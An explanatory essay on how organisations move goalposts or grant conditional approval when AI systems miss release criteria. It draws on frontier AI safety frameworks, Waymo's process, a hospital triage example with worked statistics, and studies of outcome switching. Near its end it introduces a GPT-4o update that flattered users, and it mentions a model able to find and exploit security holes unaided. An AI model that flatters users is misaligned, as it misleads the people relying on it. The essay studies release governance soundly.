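# Moving goalposts and conditional approval in AI release decisions

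## How a release decision works and how it drifts

Before an organisation puts an AI system into use, it usually sets a target the system must meet. It then runs a trial and compares the results with the target, and someone with authority approves or refuses the release. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have worked this way for decades, and AI developers have adopted parts of the procedure since 2023.

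When a system's results fall short and the organisation still wants to release it, the people in charge sometimes move the goalposts by changing what counts as passing after the results are in, so that the failed system passes. Sometimes they grant a conditional approval, which permits release before the system meets every criterion, on stated conditions that the team must meet afterwards.

### From criteria to approval

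A release criterion is a stated condition, usually a measure with a limit, that a system must meet before release or before the next stage of a project. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must bring the risk as low as they reasonably can.

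Risk management standards call for teams to write their criteria during planning, before anyone has assessed the system, so that they cannot fit the limit to the result. During planning, the team should also decide how it will measure risk and how it will choose between options such as delay and restricted release, because a failed test does not have to end the project.

The team then runs a pilot, a limited trial in real use that shows whether the system meets its criteria. Developers of general-purpose models do much of this testing before any outsider uses the model, with sets of test tasks called evaluations. The team then reports the results, and a good report covers the weaknesses of the testing as well as the scores. Ziosi and colleagues note that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave a safety margin for such weaknesses. For example,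 testers may have missed some of what a model can do, or users may find a way around a safeguard.

The results go to a release gate, a point in a project where someone must use the criteria to decide whether the system may proceed. A project can have several gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models: research on isolated computers, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

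A release gate should work as a loop. If the risk is unacceptable, the team adds safeguards and assesses the system again. This repeats until the risk is acceptable and the system can be released, or the organisation gives up. The process does not provide for releasing a system that misses its criteria.

Even a system that passes carries residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and somebody has to accept it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels stays unreleased until further safeguards bring the risk down. When OpenAI does accept the risk, it must write down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold.

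The approver is the person or body with authority to let a system through a gate. Reviewers and approvers are often different people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of safety rules for its strongest models, assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. The chief executive, or someone they name, then makes the decision and accepts the residual risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

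When a release decision is due, there are usually open items, which are known safety problems or safety tasks that remain unresolved. An approver can issue a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed even though the system does not meet a requirement. In manufacturing, where waivers have long been used, a waiver does not change the specification, so the next unit produced still has to meet it. A waiver removes the requirement for the case at hand, whereas a conditional approval postpones it. For example, an approver could waive a building's fire test, or approve the building on condition that the test is done by March.

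After approving a release, the organisation monitors the system in use. During this period, the conditions attached to the approval come due, and the organisation learns whether the pilot accurately predicted how the system would behave. OpenAI reconsiders its written assessment of its most capable models every six months. For models under the EU's AI Act, it also does so when it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds.

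### What a safety framework is

Companies that build the most capable AI models make these decisions under a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before training or release can proceed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes this as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each one, and being ready to pause if those measures are not in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of them stated conditions under which they would halt a release. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

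Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. Such a model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development.

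OpenAI's process follows much the same steps as any other release decision. OpenAI runs automated tests, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

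OpenAI relies on judgement at two points in this process. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it weighs test scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no number attached. Ziosi and colleagues also see a weakness in the thresholds, which use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, whereas aviation and nuclear power set limits on how likely a given harm may be. Relying on capabilities makes it harder to work out how much protection is enough. Aviation engineers cannot confirm that an airliner meets such a limit by testing it for a billion flight-hours, but they at least know which quantity to estimate.

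Some developers also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so it may reassure people more than it should.

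### Five ways a failed system gets through

If the results miss a criterion, the approver can refuse or send the system back for more work. There are also five ways to approve the system without fixing anything first. A single decision can combine several of them, as happened with the payroll system that Queensland Health, an Australian state health service, began using in 2010.

When a system makes too many errors, the approver can add a new criterion on which it did well, such as its speed or its record against the old way of working. The original error limit stays in the document but counts for less. Comparing a new system with an existing one is legitimate in itself. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But an organisation that adopts such a principle only after a bad result, rather than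 before its pilot, has changed the test.

Reclassifying failures changes the failure count without changing the criterion. Someone reviews the errors and decides that one was the tester's mistake, another was less serious than recorded, and a third was outside the scope of the trial. Some of these decisions may well be correct. But if the team re-examines only the failures, any cases wrongly marked as passes go uncorrected, so the failure count can only go down.

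A third way is to interpret the rule as not applying. Frameworks usually define their scope in words that people can stretch. The OpenAI framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. It also covers an incremental update when the gain in capability is unexpectedly significant. The Safety Advisory Group decides when coverage is unclear. Someone who wants a model to fall outside the framework can argue over "plausible" and "significant" without disputing any test results.

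The organisation can also rewrite the rule, which goes further than a waiver because the new text also governs later releases. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and some companies use the provision often. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reached version 3.4 in July, its ninth version in under three years. Rewrites do tend to leave a visible record. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them.

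Finally, the approver can admit that the system missed its criterion and sign anyway, on the condition that the team fixes the problem by some date. This is not strictly goalpost-moving, since the miss still counts as a miss, and on paper it is the most candid of the five. Its practical weakness is that people are already using the system while the problem remains open, and the approver has given up the easiest way to insist on a repair, which was to withhold the signature.

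### When a change is justified

Release criteria sometimes need to change because they were wrong to begin with. People write them before they have seen the system perform, and sometimes the limit is arbitrary or the measure captures the wrong thing. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place. In the 2025 version of its framework, it called that approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard.

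The wording of a threshold can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026) includes an entry on a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. A model might cross the threshold on one reading but not the other. Anthropic specified that it meant the overall rate. Clarifying such wording is ordinary maintenance, at least when no pending decision depends on it.

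Another entry in the log, about how often Anthropic evaluates its models, is harder to judge. The company's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the delay had given its teams time to draw out the model's abilities more fully, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is sensible, and the company disclosed the lapse itself, but it also doubled a limit after missing it by three days. An outsider who has only the log cannot tell how much of the change was a correction and how much was convenience.

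There is a case for openly loosening even a good rule. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it will not follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A rule that everyone ignores protects nobody, but if a company can drop any rule it finds hard to keep, its rules will constrain it only when they are easy to follow.

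### A hospital pilot

A hypothetical hospital wants to use an AI system to sort patients' written messages by urgency, so that staff can read the urgent ones first. Most of the messages are routine. A miss is an urgent message that the system classifies as less than urgent.

Before the pilot, the hospital sets its main target at no more than 2 missed messages per 1,000 urgent messages. The system misses 6 of the 1,500 urgent messages in the pilot.

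## Writing criteria before the pilot

The hospital set its target before the pilot, and the system appears to have failed it by missing 6 of 1,500 urgent messages, twice the rate the target allows. But the target was a single line that did not specify who decides whether a message was urgent, how many messages the pilot needs, or what happens if the system misses too many. Someone will now have to settle those questions already knowing which answers would let the system pass.

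Companies that test self-driving cars have the same difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several of them, found that deciding whether the evidence was enough to justify a release was harder than running more tests. One participant used structured safety arguments and still found it hard to define an acceptable level of safety. Nobody in the study reported a generally effective solution.

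### What a usable criterion contains

A criterion starts with a measure, which is what the team will count and how. To count misses, the hospital needs people to decide which messages were urgent. They should do this without seeing how the system ranked the messages, or they may resolve doubtful cases in its favour.

Some measures are too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has failed them. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which involves a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. The post calls for OpenAI to commit to a particular trend that has to accelerate. Even for the best-measured trend, the efficiency of the first stage of model training, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is wide enough that two people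 could look at the same data and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The criterion also needs a population, meaning the cases that count. A system that does well on messages to a heart clinic may do badly on messages to a skin clinic. The hospital should decide in advance whether to count messages in other languages, or messages that consist of a photograph. Otherwise, someone can later exclude the inconvenient ones.

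The next step is to set the limit, which can be absolute, like 2 in 1,000, or relative to a baseline, such as the rate at which nurses miss urgent messages. Ziosi and colleagues describe AI developers comparing their models with human performance, with their own previous model, or with competitors' models. If each release only has to be about as safe as the last one, risk can rise gradually without any release failing. A relative limit should therefore specify one baseline and use it for every release.

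The team should also write down why it chose the limit, because someone will call the limit arbitrary as soon as the system misses it. Medical researchers often leave this out. Before a full clinical trial, they may run a small pilot trial to find out whether the full one is feasible, and set criteria in advance for going ahead. Mellor, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 160 publications that reported such criteria. Only 28% gave a reason for any of the criteria, and 7.5% named who had chosen them.

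The sample size is the number of cases the pilot must include, and the decision rule turns the results into a verdict. In the simplest rule, as *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* explains, researchers calculate a figure from the pilot data, compare it with a threshold, and proceed or stop. If there are several criteria, they can require the pilot to pass all of them or use a more complex rule. They have to choose the rule before the pilot, because a system that passes three of four criteria fails if all four are required but may pass under a more complex rule.

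Finally, the criterion should state what happens if it is missed and who may change its wording. The *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* sets out such consequences for STARFISH, a trial of treatments for sudden hearing loss. The investigators expected 81 participants from at least 36 centres after nine months. If they reach their recruitment target, at least 90% of participants keep to their treatment and fewer than 5% drop out, the result is green and the trial continues unchanged. If recruitment or adherence falls below 70%, or more than 10% drop out, the result is red. Anything between is amber, and the investigators review what to change. These thresholds leave little room for argument about the colour of a result, but a red result leads only to a discussion with the steering committee and the funder about whether to continue.

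There are good reasons to allow some changes to the criteria. In *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) accept that researchers may need new criteria if they alter the pilot halfway through, but say that researchers should consult the people who helped write the old ones and publish their reasons. The same rule could apply to AI pilots, with a ban on changing a criterion because of the score.

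### How many cases the pilot needs

Sample size deserves more attention than the other parts, because a badly sized pilot can make a good criterion useless. Even if the hospital's system has a fixed true miss rate, the number of misses will vary from one pilot to another by chance. If misses are rare and independent of each other, that number follows the Poisson distribution. Write λ for the expected number of misses, which is the true rate multiplied by the number of urgent messages. The probability of exactly k misses is then

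P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (with 0! equal to 1).

For zero misses, the formula reduces to e^(−λ). When λ is 3, this is 0.0498, just under 5%. This is the basis of the statistical "rule of three", which says that if a trial of n cases produces no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,500 messages, 3/n is 0.2%, exactly the hospital's limit. So 1,500 urgent messages are just enough to show that the system meets the target, if it misses none.

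That test is very hard to pass, even for a system that meets the hospital's requirement. Suppose the system's true miss rate is 0.1%, half what the hospital allows. The expected number of misses is then 1.5, and the chance of none is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so the system would fail the test 78% of the time.

A larger pilot can afford to forgive some misses. Suppose the hospital collects 6,000 urgent messages and allows up to 6 misses. For the same good system, λ is now 6, and the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 misses:

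e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 18 + 36 + 54 + 64.8 + 64.8) = 0.00248 × 244.6 = 0.61

For a system exactly at the limit of 0.2%, λ is 12:

e^(−12) × (1 + 12 + 72 + 288 + 864 + 2,073.6 + 4,147.2) = 0.00000614 × 7,457.8 = 0.046

The larger pilot is as strict as the small one with a system at the limit, but it passes the good system 61% of the time instead of 22%. The same calculation gives the chance of passing under other rules:

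| Urgent messages and misses allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% (the limit) | True rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, none | 22% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,500, up to 3 | 93% | 65% | 15% |
| 6,000, up to 6 | 61% | 4.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000, up to 12 | 79% | 3.9% | under 0.1% |

The second row is probably what most people at the hospital had in mind, since 3 misses in 1,500 is 2 per 1,000. Good systems usually pass under that rule, but a system that misses twice as many messages as the hospital allows also has a 15% chance of passing. The hospital's one-line target fits either of the first two rows. If the pilot had produced 2 misses, two managers could have read the target correctly and still disagreed about whether the system passed.

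The system missed 6 messages, which fails under both readings. But the sample was small enough that the system's supporters can blame bad luck, and they might be right, because a system exactly at the limit would miss 6 or more of 1,500 messages about 8% of the time. At the same rate, the system would have missed 24 of 6,000 messages in the larger pilot. A system at the limit would miss at least 24 in fewer than 0.2% of such pilots, so bad luck would not be a credible explanation.

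Mellor and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine, where a small pilot can miss a firm threshold by chance alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says in a technical report that tests of model capabilities should have enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects.

Larger samples take longer to collect, and staff have to read and label every message. If 1,500 urgent messages take three months to arrive, 6,000 take a year. The formula also assumes that misses don't come in clusters. If a system fails on one common way of describing chest pain, it will miss many such messages, and a sample of 6,000 will be weaker evidence than the table suggests. A hospital that cannot wait a year could reasonably accept weaker evidence, as long as it decides to do so before it sees any results.

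After doing the arithmetic, the hospital could have written its criterion like this. Two nurses, who cannot see the system's ranking, label every message that patients send to the pilot clinics until they have found 6,000 urgent ones. The system passes if it ranks at most 6 of them as less than urgent. If it misses more, the hospital does not extend the system to other clinics, and the supplier must fix it and repeat the pilot on new messages. Only the patient safety committee may change these terms, and only before anyone has compared the system's rankings with the nurses' labels.

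### Bright lines and judgement

The hospital's rewritten criterion is a bright line, a limit that settles the matter without further discussion. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, uses bright lines for dangerous capabilities. It lists public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with a blank beside each one for the developer's limit and some reference scores as a guide. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. A developer would fill in a limit well below all three scores.

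These tests measure dangerous abilities, so the model has to score below the limit on every benchmark. If it reaches any limit, stricter rules take effect immediately. The responsible team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and the developer begins a much more thorough evaluation. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate for the model's capabilities, it stops developing more advanced models until it can. A committee has to approve any change to the limits at least two weeks before it takes effect.

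Bright lines work well here because crossing one first leads to more testing. A false alarm adds some weeks of work, so the developer can set the limits low and follow them without argument. Following them would be much harder if crossing one meant cancelling a product.

The numbers themselves are uncertain. METR notes in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a fuller template based on European and Californian rules, that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. The limits can also change quickly. In the August version, a model reached the risk tier for automated AI research if it could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take human experts at least 8 hours. In November, METR raised this to 40 hours and also raised the level of security required at that tier. No release depended on the template, but if a developer made the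 same edit to its own framework, a model that could handle 20-hour projects would drop out of the tier unless it met the alternative test of more than doubling the speed of researchers' work.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, like the Preparedness Framework, starts with test scores set in advance as warning signs. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then weighs other evidence, such as outside evaluations and experts' attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour, and reaches "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

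Sometimes this judgement makes the process stricter. OpenAI treats a one-off test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. However, the wording also allows OpenAI to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold even when it scores above the preset level. The framework does not list these levels, so someone reading only that document could not tell when this had happened.

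### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published one of the fullest accounts of a release process that relies on judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it deploys a new version of its driving system.

Many of Waymo's criteria concern how the system drives. To test collision avoidance, Waymo puts the system through conflicts that other road users start and compares it with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score. Waymo also predicts the system's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers. Other criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars get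 stranded or stop where they should not.

The rest are about whether staff have done their safety work, including cybersecurity and monitoring cars already on the road. For example, a risk that remains above "very low" after the engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue". Someone must review and approve it, and the team has a set time to resolve it.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation, so the people who judge the release commit to targets before they see the results. Every criterion has an owner with technical expertise, who recommends a target. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the recommendations, and a Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes. After the tests, the owners report the results, the committee drafts a recommendation, and the Board decides on the release.

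Waymo also usually treats new measures as background information at first, and makes them formal criteria only after a further internal process. This makes it harder to introduce a flattering measure in the middle of a decision, but background measures can still influence the recommendation.

There is no formula for combining the twelve results. No criterion outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom leads Waymo to judge the risk unreasonable, although Favarò and colleagues mention that a single event has blocked an entire deployment. They argue that nobody can yet add up such different risks into a single number, so the Board has to form an overall view.

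The Board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the new version gradually, cap the number of miles the fleet may drive, or allow fewer miles in a city where the system handles conditions less predictably. These options are much better than a choice between yes and no, but they can also make a weak result easier to approve. A mileage cap, for example, reduces the expected number of crashes without making each mile any safer.

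Waymo's account covers two parts of a usable criterion well: the measures and who decides. It leaves out the numerical targets and the amount of testing behind each result, and the decision rule is the Board's opinion. A separate team of safety experts writes Waymo's safety case, and another internal reviewer checks that work for bias, but outsiders cannot find out how often the Board has approved a version that missed a target.

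### The case for judgement, and where pressure enters

Favarò and colleagues are right that a fixed number can be a poor guide. One reason is that once most models score close to 100% on a test, their scores no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, METR's template lists 85.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 91.8% for o1, which came out later that year.

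People also game numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may do this with the thresholds and definitions that regulators use to classify AI systems. In a hospital, a system that marks every message as urgent would meet the limit on missed urgent messages and still be useless. The hospital could add a limit on false alarms, but a supplier with enough at stake may find another gap. A sensible approver would notice the trick without needing a rule against it.

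Medical researchers now largely favour flexible criteria. Mellor and colleagues' 2023 recommendations describe criteria as "guidelines rather than rules" and advise researchers to consider them together, in context. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, a set of tips for pilots that form the first phase of a full trial, recommends criteria that are firm enough to keep the team ambitious but loose enough to let it fix early problems.

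This advice does not fully apply to AI releases. A pilot trial mostly tests whether researchers can recruit and keep patients. If they go ahead when they shouldn't, they usually waste years of work and money. When a hospital or an AI company makes the same mistake, its users and the public may get hurt, which calls for less flexibility.

The main objection to judgement is that pressure can influence it, but pressure can also influence a fixed criterion if the person who sets it wants the project to continue. For *How are progression decisions made following external randomised pilot trials?*, Mellor, Dutton and colleagues (2022) interviewed 35 people who had worked on pilot trials. Participants often raised the problem of personal interest. Funding for a full trial helps the lead researcher's career, which makes it tempting to set loose criteria that the pilot is sure to meet.

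In the 2021 review, written criteria also did little to stop projects that missed them. Of the publications, 37 reported completed pilots. Only 17 of those had strictly met all their criteria, yet 30 planned to proceed to a full trial, so at least 13 of the 20 that fell short planned to go ahead anyway. Some were probably right to, because a pilot is meant to find fixable problems.

One way to keep the benefits of judgement is to let approvers refuse a system that passed if they see a problem the test results didn't show. To approve a system that failed, they would need a waiver with a name and a reason on it. The hospital's committee could then turn down a system that missed only 5 of 6,000 urgent messages because all 5 came from patients describing a stroke. It would need a waiver to approve a system that missed 7, even if it thought 7 was close enough.

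## Judging a missed target

The hospital in the example never wrote the longer criterion. It has only its one-line target, which allows 2 missed urgent messages per 1,000, and a system that missed 6 of 1,500, or 4 per 1,000.

A committee now has to decide what to do. Suppose some of its members have spent a year on the project, and the nurses in the pilot clinics like the system. Supporters can argue for approval without relaxing the limit or reclassifying any of the misses. They can say that 6 misses are too few to prove a failure, or point to something else the system did well.

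### Who has to prove what

Six misses could be bad luck. A system exactly at the limit would miss 3 messages on average, and its chance of missing 5 or fewer is

e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 3.375 + 2.025) = 0.0498 × 18.4 = 0.916

The remaining 8% is the chance of 6 or more misses. Researchers conventionally reject a hypothesis only when, if it were true, a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time. A supporter can therefore correctly call the result consistent with the target.

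The pilot's 6 misses are also consistent with a much worse system. The hospital can estimate how much worse by calculating the one-sided 95% upper bound, the miss rate at which only 5% of pilots would produce 6 misses or fewer. That rate is 0.79%, or 11.84 expected misses in 1,500 messages, about four times the hospital's limit.

A bad system is more likely to produce this result than a borderline one. The chance of exactly 6 misses is 16% if the true miss rate is 0.4%, and 5% if it is 0.2%. So the pilot gives moderate evidence that the system fails the target and no evidence that it passes.

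The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, and neither has made a statistical mistake. If critics must prove that the system falls short of the target, the hospital approves it unless there are at least 7 misses. A system exactly at the limit would have that many in only about 3% of pilots. If the supplier must prove that the system meets the target, the system has to get through all 1,500 messages without a miss. With 1 to 6 misses, the hospital would approve the system under the first rule and refuse it under the second.

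| True miss rate | Chance of approval if critics must prove failure (up to 6 misses) | Chance of approval if the supplier must prove success (no misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 22% |
| 0.2% (the limit) | 97% | 5.0% |
| 0.4% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 0.6% | 21% | under 0.1% |

Putting the burden of proof on critics also gives suppliers a reason to run small pilots. With 300 urgent messages, critics would need 3 misses to prove their case, because a system at the limit would produce 2 or more about 12% of the time. A system that misses 0.4% of urgent messages would then win approval 88% of the time, compared with 61% in the larger pilot.

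The supplier should have to prove that the system is safe enough. The hospital ran a pilot because it did not know whether it was, and a pilot that merely fails to prove the system unsafe leaves that question open. Patients would suffer the harm from a wrong approval, and they had no say in the decision. OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the same side when it treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it cannot rule that out.

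Refusing a good system also does harm. If urgent messages now wait for hours behind routine ones, some patients would be better off with the system, and the strict rule would refuse a system 78% of the time even if its miss rate were half the permitted rate. This is a good reason to run a larger pilot, in which a good system has a fair chance of passing, but not to interpret a small pilot's results leniently. If the hospital had planned for 6,000 urgent messages and allowed 6 misses, this system would have reached that limit in the first quarter of the pilot.

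### Finding something the system did well

Supporters who lose the argument about luck can still propose a substitute criterion on which the system looks good. Most substitutes are sensible things to measure, so they are hard to argue against in a meeting.

One kind is a secondary benefit. Suppose nurses now answer the average urgent message in 20 minutes instead of two hours. If delays harm patients, faster answers to the 1,494 urgent messages that the system caught might do more good than the 6 misses did harm. But the hospital never decided how many misses it would accept in return for a given saving in time. If the committee decides that now, it will already know which answer leads to approval. The average wait can also fall even if a few urgent messages go unanswered until the next day.

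A supporter might instead suggest a weaker comparison. Perhaps an old audit found that nurses working without the system overlooked 5 urgent messages per 1,000, which makes the system's 4 per 1,000 look like progress. The committee would need to know whether the audit defined a miss the same way and covered similar messages. It should also ask why the hospital chose a limit of 2 if its own staff were missing 5. One possible reason is that a nurse who misjudges a message often notices the mistake on a second reading, while a message in the routine queue may not get a second reading that day.

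Favourable subgroups are easy to find even when they mean nothing. Suppose the pilot ran in five clinics, each with 300 urgent messages, and the system is equally likely to miss a message in any of them. Six misses can fall among five clinics in 5^6 = 15,625 ways. For every clinic to have at least one miss, one clinic must have two and the others one each, which can happen in 5 × 15 × 24 = 1,800 ways. The probability that at least one clinic has no misses is therefore

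1 − 1,800 / 15,625 = 0.88

So there is an 88% chance that at least one clinic will have a perfect record, and someone can then propose starting there. By the rule of three, no misses in 300 messages only shows that the true miss rate is probably below 1%, which is five times the limit. The clinic might really be safer, perhaps because its patients write more clearly, but the hospital would need new messages from that clinic to find out.

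A system could get excellent satisfaction scores from nurses or patients and still fail in exactly the way the hospital was worried about. Nurses mostly see the messages the system ranked as urgent, so they may like having a shorter list without knowing what is missing from it. Patients whose messages sat in the routine queue may never learn why they waited. User satisfaction is still the most tempting substitute for the missed target, because nobody wants to take away a tool that staff like.

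Each of these measures might look good by luck alone, and the risk grows as the committee considers more of them. If there are m measures, each with probability p of looking good by chance, and they are independent of each other, the probability that at least one looks good is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose a system has no real advantage on any of five independent measures, but has a 20% chance of showing an apparent advantage on each. The chance that it shows one on at least one measure is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. With ten measures, the chance rises to 89%.

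Real measures tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure. For example, nurses who answer messages faster are probably also more satisfied. If the five measures amounted to only three independent ones, the chance would be 49%, and if they always moved together, it would be 20%. However, 20% is too low for some substitutes, as the example of the best clinic shows.

These calculations depend on how many measures people looked at, including those they dropped. A committee that hears only about the faster answers cannot tell whether the project team checked one measure or twenty.

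### Evidence that people fit criteria to results

Psychology experiments on hiring suggest that honest people do this too. In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants in three studies judged men and women who had applied for jobs that people associate with one sex. Applicants for one of these jobs, police chief, were either male or female and either streetwise or formally educated (Albiston, *Empirically-Based Search Practices*, 2012), so the researchers could separate the effect of an applicant's strengths from the effect of the applicant's sex.

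The participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more importance to whichever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex had. They did not credit men and women with different strengths. A participant who wanted a male police chief could therefore cite a real qualification whether the man was educated or streetwise, on the grounds that the job needed education or that it needed street experience.

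The hospital's committee could go wrong in the same way. Everyone on it may agree that the system missed 6 messages and that nurses answered faster, but the bias would affect how much weight they give each fact. Checking the data more carefully would not correct that.

Uhlmann and Cohen also tested a remedy. When participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that choosing criteria late helped cause the bias, because changing only the order of events removed it.

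Participants in the hiring experiments had no career or budget riding on the result, but approvers of an AI system often do. An approver may also have inherited the criteria and feel less bound by them than a participant who had just chosen them. In the pilot trials that Mellor and colleagues reviewed, most of the teams that fell short of their written criteria planned to go ahead anyway. Committing to criteria early can keep people from deceiving themselves about what they value, but it does not stop someone who knows the system failed and still wants to release it.

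Medical research shows what happens when criteria are public but few people check them. Researchers running a clinical trial should name its outcomes before it starts. The primary outcome is the main result they will use to judge the treatment, and secondary outcomes are other results of interest. If they swap outcomes after seeing the data, they can report whichever came out well.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how often the published outcomes of clinical trials differed from the planned ones. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the trial's earlier protocol or, if none was available, its public registry entry. One researcher assessed each trial, a second checked the assessment, and a senior colleague repeated it. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that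 require researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. The researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes, but only 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added new outcomes and declared only about 14% of them as new, leaving 365 undeclared, an average of 5.4 per trial.

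These figures do not measure cheating, because Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's motives or work out whether each change made a treatment look better. Some researchers may only have been careless. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that found eight studies of how switching affected statistical significance, and the switches favoured significant results in half the trials.

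The project counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the switch in the published report, since there are often valid reasons to change an outcome. Researchers could therefore change almost anything as long as they said so. Most of those who switched outcomes still didn't declare it, although doing so would have taken only a sentence or two.

The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results. People who approve AI systems can make both arguments, but the second is circular when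 the dispute is about which results are the main ones.

An outsider could still detect these switches because the researchers had put their plans on record, though each trial took up to seven hours to check. Nobody could detect a similar switch from the release rules that Waymo and OpenAI publish, because those rules leave out the numerical limits.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, despite its own testers' doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's standard tests. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version so that the company can compare their reactions with everyone else's.

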